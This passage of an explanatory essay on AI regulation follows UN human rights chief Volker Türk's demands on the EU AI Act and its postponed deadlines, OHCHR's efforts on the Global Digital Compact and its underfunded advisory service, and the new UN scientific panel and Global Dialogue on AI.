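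The refusal on national security is probably the most serious. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does cover policing and border control, with exceptions. Türk had argued that these fields need more safeguards than others because the state's powers there are so intrusive. If a government ran the camera in the square purely for national security, the Act would not apply, but the government would still have to follow its human rights treaties, including the four tests.

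Türk can't claim much credit for the demands that succeeded. Parliament already supported the bans he endorsed. In EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023), over 115 organizations had attacked self-classification two months before he did. More than 60 groups had asked for impact assessments and for the Act to cover national security, according to Statewatch's *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*. But his letter gave campaigners a prominent ally. In the last days of the talks, they listed him as a supporter of Parliament's bans in Amnesty International's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023).

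### When the rules apply

The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission has published non-binding guidelines on how to interpret them, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The dates are now:

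- **2 December 2026:** two new bans, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material.
- **2 December 2027:** the rules for high-risk uses such as policing, migration, hiring and welfare, including impact assessments.
- **2 August 2028:** the rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.
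- **2 August 2030:** the deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using when the rules began to apply.

The rules are even looser for a private company's older systems. If a company starts selling hiring software in November 2027, the high-risk rules never apply to that software, including new copies sold later, unless the company significantly changes the design.

### What the letter leaves out

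Most of Türk's demands to the EU concern surveillance and automated decisions about people. He did not mention generative AI or general-purpose models, although he addressed a summit on generative AI three weeks later. His closest reference was to B-Tech's work with leading AI companies, which he cited as evidence that impact assessments are feasible.

The Act nevertheless has separate rules for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Türk aimed his later demand for incident reports mainly at other governments, because few frontier companies are in the EU.

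In New Delhi in February 2026, Sharma asked Türk which guardrails generative AI needed most urgently. Türk drew a comparison with the testing of new medicines and said companies should assess the human rights impact of their tools when they design, roll out and market them. He did not propose a ban. This is consistent with the 2021 rule, because most uses of a chatbot violate nobody's rights, so a ban on the whole technology would be hard to justify, much harder than a ban on one thing it can do.

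The EU's new ban on sexual images covers systems designed to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers any system that can foreseeably make such images if the company hasn't installed reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the European Parliament and Council, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently less likely.

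This partly answers how many abusive images are too many, though regulators still have to decide what "sufficiently" means. The hypothetical image generator whose filter stops 90% of such images might be legal if no competitor can do better, but illegal if the best filters stop 99%.

### Medicines, cars and aircraft

The usual objection to such regulation is that it stifles innovation. Large companies can afford assessments more easily than start-ups, so strict rules could entrench the few giants whose power Türk fears. Delay can also hurt people, since patients can't benefit from a system that detects cancer early until it is approved.

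EU lawmakers accepted part of this objection. They justified the postponement by saying that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. But they left the existing bans in force and added two more. The objection is weaker against bans on narrow uses than against duties that apply to thousands of ordinary businesses, because very few companies need to scrape images of strangers' faces or digitally undress people in photographs.

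Türk replied to the objection in his July 2026 remarks in Geneva. According to the United Nations transcript, he denied that there was a trade-off and said people trust medicines, cars and aircraft because of their safety standards. He added that a new drug can take 10 to 15 years to reach the market and that many drugs fail along the way.

That figure rather undermines his denial, because some patients die while a drug that would have saved them is still in trials. Türk could acknowledge this trade-off, which most people think is worth making, without weakening his case. His proportionality test weighs a benefit against a burden, and lawmakers could apply it to a proposed AI rule as well as to a police camera.

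The comparison with medicines works best for systems with a defined use. A company tests a blood pressure drug on people with high blood pressure, at a particular dose, and a regulator decides whether the benefits outweigh the side effects. Somebody could test facial recognition or welfare software in much the same way, by measuring how often it is wrong and for whom. Türk's letter to the EU was mostly about systems like these.

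A general-purpose model has no defined use. It can draft a lease, comfort a widow, explain a rash and write a computer virus, and its developer can't run a trial for every purpose users will think of. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes, but those drugs have already passed a trial for another purpose. A ten-year trial would also be useless for a model that its developer replaces within months. A regulator can instead test the model for particular dangers, such as helping with cyberattacks, and require a hospital or bank to test it again for the job it will do there.

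Cars and aircraft are better comparisons for such a model. Regulators set standards for brakes and crash safety rather than testing a car for every journey, drivers need a licence, and manufacturers recall cars with dangerous faults. Aviation investigators publish what they learn from accidents so that other airlines and manufacturers can avoid the same mistakes. The incident reporting that Türk requested in September 2026 would be a first step towards a similar system for AI.

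## What his office asked of UN bodies and what it got

Türk's office, OHCHR, is part of the UN but has no vote there, just as it has none in the EU. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted member states to agree on a Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on issues from internet access to AI. In April 2023, OHCHR sent those states written recommendations under eight headings. Campaign groups and companies also made written submissions.

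### What OHCHR asked for

The call for submissions listed human rights as one theme among several. OHCHR wanted them to be the framework for every theme, so that diplomats wouldn't address rights in one chapter and overlook them in the chapters on data and AI. It argued that building on human rights treaties, which already bind states, would be quick and make agreement easier. OHCHR also argued that this approach would avoid reopening old questions, which might leave people with less protection than they already had.

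On AI, the submission mostly repeated OHCHR's 2021 report, including its calls for bans and moratoria. The office also asked states to make human rights due diligence compulsory for technology companies, have independent bodies oversee AI, and make sure victims get a remedy. It asked governments to avoid any AI system that could seriously harm people's rights and that nobody can properly audit. The AI section had nothing specific on generative AI, although ChatGPT had been out for months.

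### What states accepted

States adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. OHCHR got about half of what it wanted on the structure. Paragraph 8 bases the whole Compact on international law, including human rights law, and in paragraph 22 states promise to uphold that law throughout the life cycle of digital technologies. But most of the detailed human rights commitments appear under one of the Compact's five objectives.

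In July 2024, 37 organizations and individuals complained that the references to human rights law in the draft Global Digital Compact were too weak and patchy. ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) cites a paragraph on surveillance that mentioned only "international law". The signatories wanted the paragraph to rule out mass surveillance and include the four tests that OHCHR applies to interference with privacy.

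OHCHR had more success on oversight and remedy. In paragraph 23, states commit to safeguards that include due diligence and "effective oversight and remedy mechanisms". The quoted phrase is missing from the May 2024 draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), but appears in the June draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024). The negotiators therefore strengthened the text here, though they weakened it elsewhere. However, OHCHR had asked for independent oversight, and a ministry could describe its oversight as effective even if it were checking its own software.

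OHCHR wanted states to require companies to carry out due diligence, but paragraph 25 of the Compact only calls on companies to do so, as the UN Guiding Principles already did.

The Compact includes no bans or moratoria. The July brief had asked for a commitment to stop using technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights. The General Assembly had already accepted similar wording in a December 2023 resolution on digital technologies, which the brief cites, and in a March 2024 resolution on AI. On this point the Compact is weaker than two texts that the same states had adopted within the previous year.

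The fourth revision removed similar tests from the passage on internet shutdowns. The third had allowed restrictions on internet access only if they were legal, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. The fourth referred instead to national legislation that complies with international law, which DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) calls a major missed opportunity. The adopted paragraph tells states to refrain from shutdowns but does not restore the tests.

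The Global Digital Compact left out military AI. Negotiators inserted references to the "non-military domain" from the second revision on, as Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) notes, and states dealt with autonomous weapons in a separate part of the Pact. OHCHR had listed national security among the fields that regulators should address first.

### One clause in five versions

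OHCHR also had something to gain for itself. Guterres had called for a human rights advisory service within the office, which would answer questions from governments, companies and others about human rights and technology. A small country drafting its first law on facial recognition, for example, could ask Geneva for help. The paragraph on this service changed in every draft:

| Version | What states would do | Who would pay |
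|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, April 2024 | Ask the Secretary-General for a proposal to establish the service | Not specified |
| Revision 1, May 2024 | Support his call for the service | Voluntary donors |
| Revision 2, 26 June 2024 | Take note of OHCHR's efforts, including establishing the service | OHCHR, from existing resources |
| Revision 3, 11 July 2024 | Acknowledge OHCHR's efforts to give advice through a service | OHCHR, from existing resources, and voluntary donors |
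| Adopted text, September 2024 | The same, but "within existing mandate" | Voluntary donors |

Under the zero draft, as described in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, the Secretary-General would have put a plan to the General Assembly within a year, presumably with a budget, and states would have had to accept or reject it. Revision 1 replaced this with political support and left funding to donors.

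Revision 2 was the draft least favorable to OHCHR. Its wording included "take note", which in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval, and "within existing resources", which meant that OHCHR could set up the service only by taking staff and money from its other work.

United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) is slightly more supportive of OHCHR and again lets it raise money. But the "UN Digital Human Rights Advisory Service" became "an advisory service on human rights in the digital space", which could describe a very small operation. The final version rules out any new powers for OHCHR and gives the service no claim on the UN's regular budget.

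The July brief regretted the weakening and warned that without the service OHCHR's work on technology could "gather dust on the shelf". The zero draft already made the service available only "upon request", and an advisory service needs requests to be useful, so Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking the Global Digital Compact* (2026) is wrong to blame the final text for that condition. The lost decision and the lost budget matter more. CIVICUS Lens' *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights* is more positive and treats the mention of the service as an innovation, though it also points out the reliance on voluntary funding. OHCHR can at least show donors that a text adopted by the General Assembly mentions the service.

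It is hard to say which states wanted the clause weakened, because governments negotiated behind closed doors from July 2024. They considered revision 3 under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless somebody objects in time. Delegates had 72 hours, according to Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024). Global Radar's *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) names the EU and the G77, a large group of developing countries, among those that objected, but they could have been objecting to almost anything in the document.

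In the October debate recorded in the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024), the United Kingdom welcomed the advisory service and the EU said that OHCHR had a "crucial role" in carrying out the Compact. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, had told the September summit that Russia and many other countries could not support a stronger OHCHR, which he accused of bias and of condoning Western interests. His speech, *Statement by Deputy Foreign Minister of the Russian Federation Sergey Vershinin*, does not mention the service, but Russia probably did not favour it.

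### Building the service without a budget

OHCHR has made modest progress since then. It held a side event with the United Kingdom and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments, on how the service could help carry out the Compact. It planned to expand pilot projects on a few topics in 2025 and to widen the work in 2026, if it could find the money. The United Nations' *Objective 3.2* page, which tracks the Compact's commitments, lists the event as completed and the expansion as in progress.

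OHCHR asked donors for $500 million in 2025 and received only $257.8 million, according to fundsforNGOs (2026). In February 2026 Türk said his office was in "survival mode". It had laid off about 300 of its 2,000 staff and reduced its presence in 17 countries, according to UN News (2026). An advisory service on technology has to compete for donations with programmes for Indigenous peoples and support for journalists, both of which OHCHR had already cut.

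A place in the regular budget would not have guaranteed the service full funding, since OHCHR received only $191.5 million of the $246 million that states had approved for it in 2025. But it would have given the service permanent posts, at least on paper. Donors can stop funding it at any time, and a government that pays for advice on human rights and technology may become less willing to do so if the advice is about its own police.

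### The governments that objected

OHCHR had expected existing human rights law to make agreement easier, but several governments objected to the part of the text that relied on it. In October 2024, Venezuela's delegate complained that the Pact and its annexes promoted a "human rights approach" instead of one centred on development, and that this upset the balance between the UN's work on development, security and human rights.

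The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, makes a fuller version of this case. It argues that the Compact is based on a Western approach to human rights and gives companies and civil society the same standing as states. In its view, this mainly strengthens rich countries, which already lead in technology, while poorer countries care more about getting online and controlling their own digital space.

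This argument has some merit. When states negotiated the Compact, 2.6 billion people had no internet connection, and the right to challenge an algorithm's decision is a remote concern for someone who can't load a web page. But connecting those people is the Compact's first objective, and OHCHR, in its own submission, treats affordable internet access as a precondition for exercising rights online. States can pursue both connectivity and human rights. Governments that censor the internet also have other reasons to prefer a text that omits human rights.

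The complaint about procedure is stronger. Pakistan, speaking for 16 countries including China, Egypt and Russia, objected that diplomats from a few countries had written successive drafts instead of letting everyone negotiate line by line. Civil society groups were also unhappy because they could no longer see the drafts.

The Compact went ahead despite this. At the summit, Russia proposed a last-minute amendment, but the General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it, according to TASS. CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now* reports that Russia and Argentina then dissociated themselves from the Compact. Chequeado's *Pact for the future* (2024) explains that Argentina's decision had no immediate legal consequences because the agreement isn't binding.

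The United States, which was not one of OHCHR's usual opponents, also resisted its reading of the law. It supported the Compact but told the General Assembly there was "no valid basis" for claiming that international law requires data protection. OHCHR considers data privacy laws a prerequisite for protecting the right to privacy in the context of AI. The disagreement matters for generative AI because developers train their models on huge amounts of data, some of it personal.

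### The engineers' worry

The technical community that runs the internet objected that the Compact gave governments too much say, while Russia thought it gave too much to companies and civil society. Engineers, companies, academics and governments have traditionally managed the internet together through open forums. In July 2024 Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, who helped invent the internet and the web, joined others in signing an open letter to warn that the Compact could lead to more centralized governance.

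DNSRF found the same fears in the written submissions to the first consultation. Contributors did not want the UN to duplicate existing bodies such as the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to everyone, particularly if only states could vote in the new bodies. The July brief added that many of the old discussions took place in Geneva and other cities, while the new ones would move to UN headquarters in New York, where civil society groups face significant restrictions on access.

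OHCHR largely agreed with the engineers. In its submission, it asked states to preserve and strengthen the shared model of internet governance, and said the model's openness had made the internet more resilient. This position is compatible with Türk's wish for tougher regulation, though not perfectly, because governments can write binding rules together with companies, victims and experts, but companies usually send more people to the meetings.

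Other countries saw the existing arrangements as a club. China's delegate said in October 2024 that a "small circle" should not monopolize the governance of new technologies. A poor country that can't afford to send experts to a dozen technical forums a year does have a vote in the General Assembly, equal to that of the United States. (It also has a vote equal to China's, which Beijing may enjoy less.)

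The change was smaller than the engineers had feared. DNSRF judged that the engineers could accept the fourth revision, but it expected the same dispute during the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, which had led to the Forum's creation. Türk spoke at the anniversary event in Geneva in July 2025, while states were preparing that review. In December the General Assembly completed the review and made the Forum permanent.

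### The Human Rights Council and the Advisory Body

OHCHR had an easier time in the Human Rights Council, which deals only with human rights. On 14 July 2023, two days after Türk's speech on the limits of AI, the Council adopted resolution 53/29 on new and emerging digital technologies. Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea proposed it. The Council adopted it without a vote, although China and India dissociated themselves from the text.

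The resolution asked OHCHR to map what UN human rights bodies had already done and recommended on such technologies, including AI, and to report back in 2024. The mapping doesn't make those recommendations binding, but it counters the common claim that no law covers AI, and it gave OHCHR a formal reason to keep working on the subject. The office presented the report in Geneva the same summer that states in New York were cutting back its advisory service.

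In October 2023, three months after Türk had tentatively proposed an international advisory body, Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024, days before the Summit of the Future.

Human rights law is one of the report's guiding principles, together with the UN Charter and the UN's development goals. OHCHR had asked the Compact's negotiators for a similar grounding in rights. The report's seven recommendations are about institutions: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of them is a ban or a legal duty to assess risks to human rights, and the proposed institutions could operate without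 ever telling a company to stop.

States took up the first two ideas in the Compact but were less receptive to others. The EU called the global fund "only one potential option", and the United States said it did not support a new UN office on AI.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly set up the two new bodies on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe how facial recognition affects a minority neighbourhood but can't tell a government to stop using it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others. Neither body may deal with military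 AI.

The part of the resolution most useful to Türk is its list of topics for the Dialogue, which includes the respect, protection and promotion of human rights, as well as transparency, accountability and human oversight. The list includes human rights as one theme among several, which is close to the arrangement OHCHR had argued against in 2023. A guaranteed place on the agenda still has some value, because opponents can't easily exclude the subject from the discussion.

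The consensus was gone by February 2026, when the General Assembly approved Guterres's 40 candidates for the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States cast one of the two votes against. The panel can study American companies without American support, but it has no power to make them hand over information about their models, and those companies hold much of the best evidence on what frontier AI can do.

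The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. OHCHR helped run the session on human rights, where Türk argued for human oversight and safety standards. His office had a larger role than in 2023, when it could only submit a document. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, and states will also hold their first review of the Compact that year, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*.
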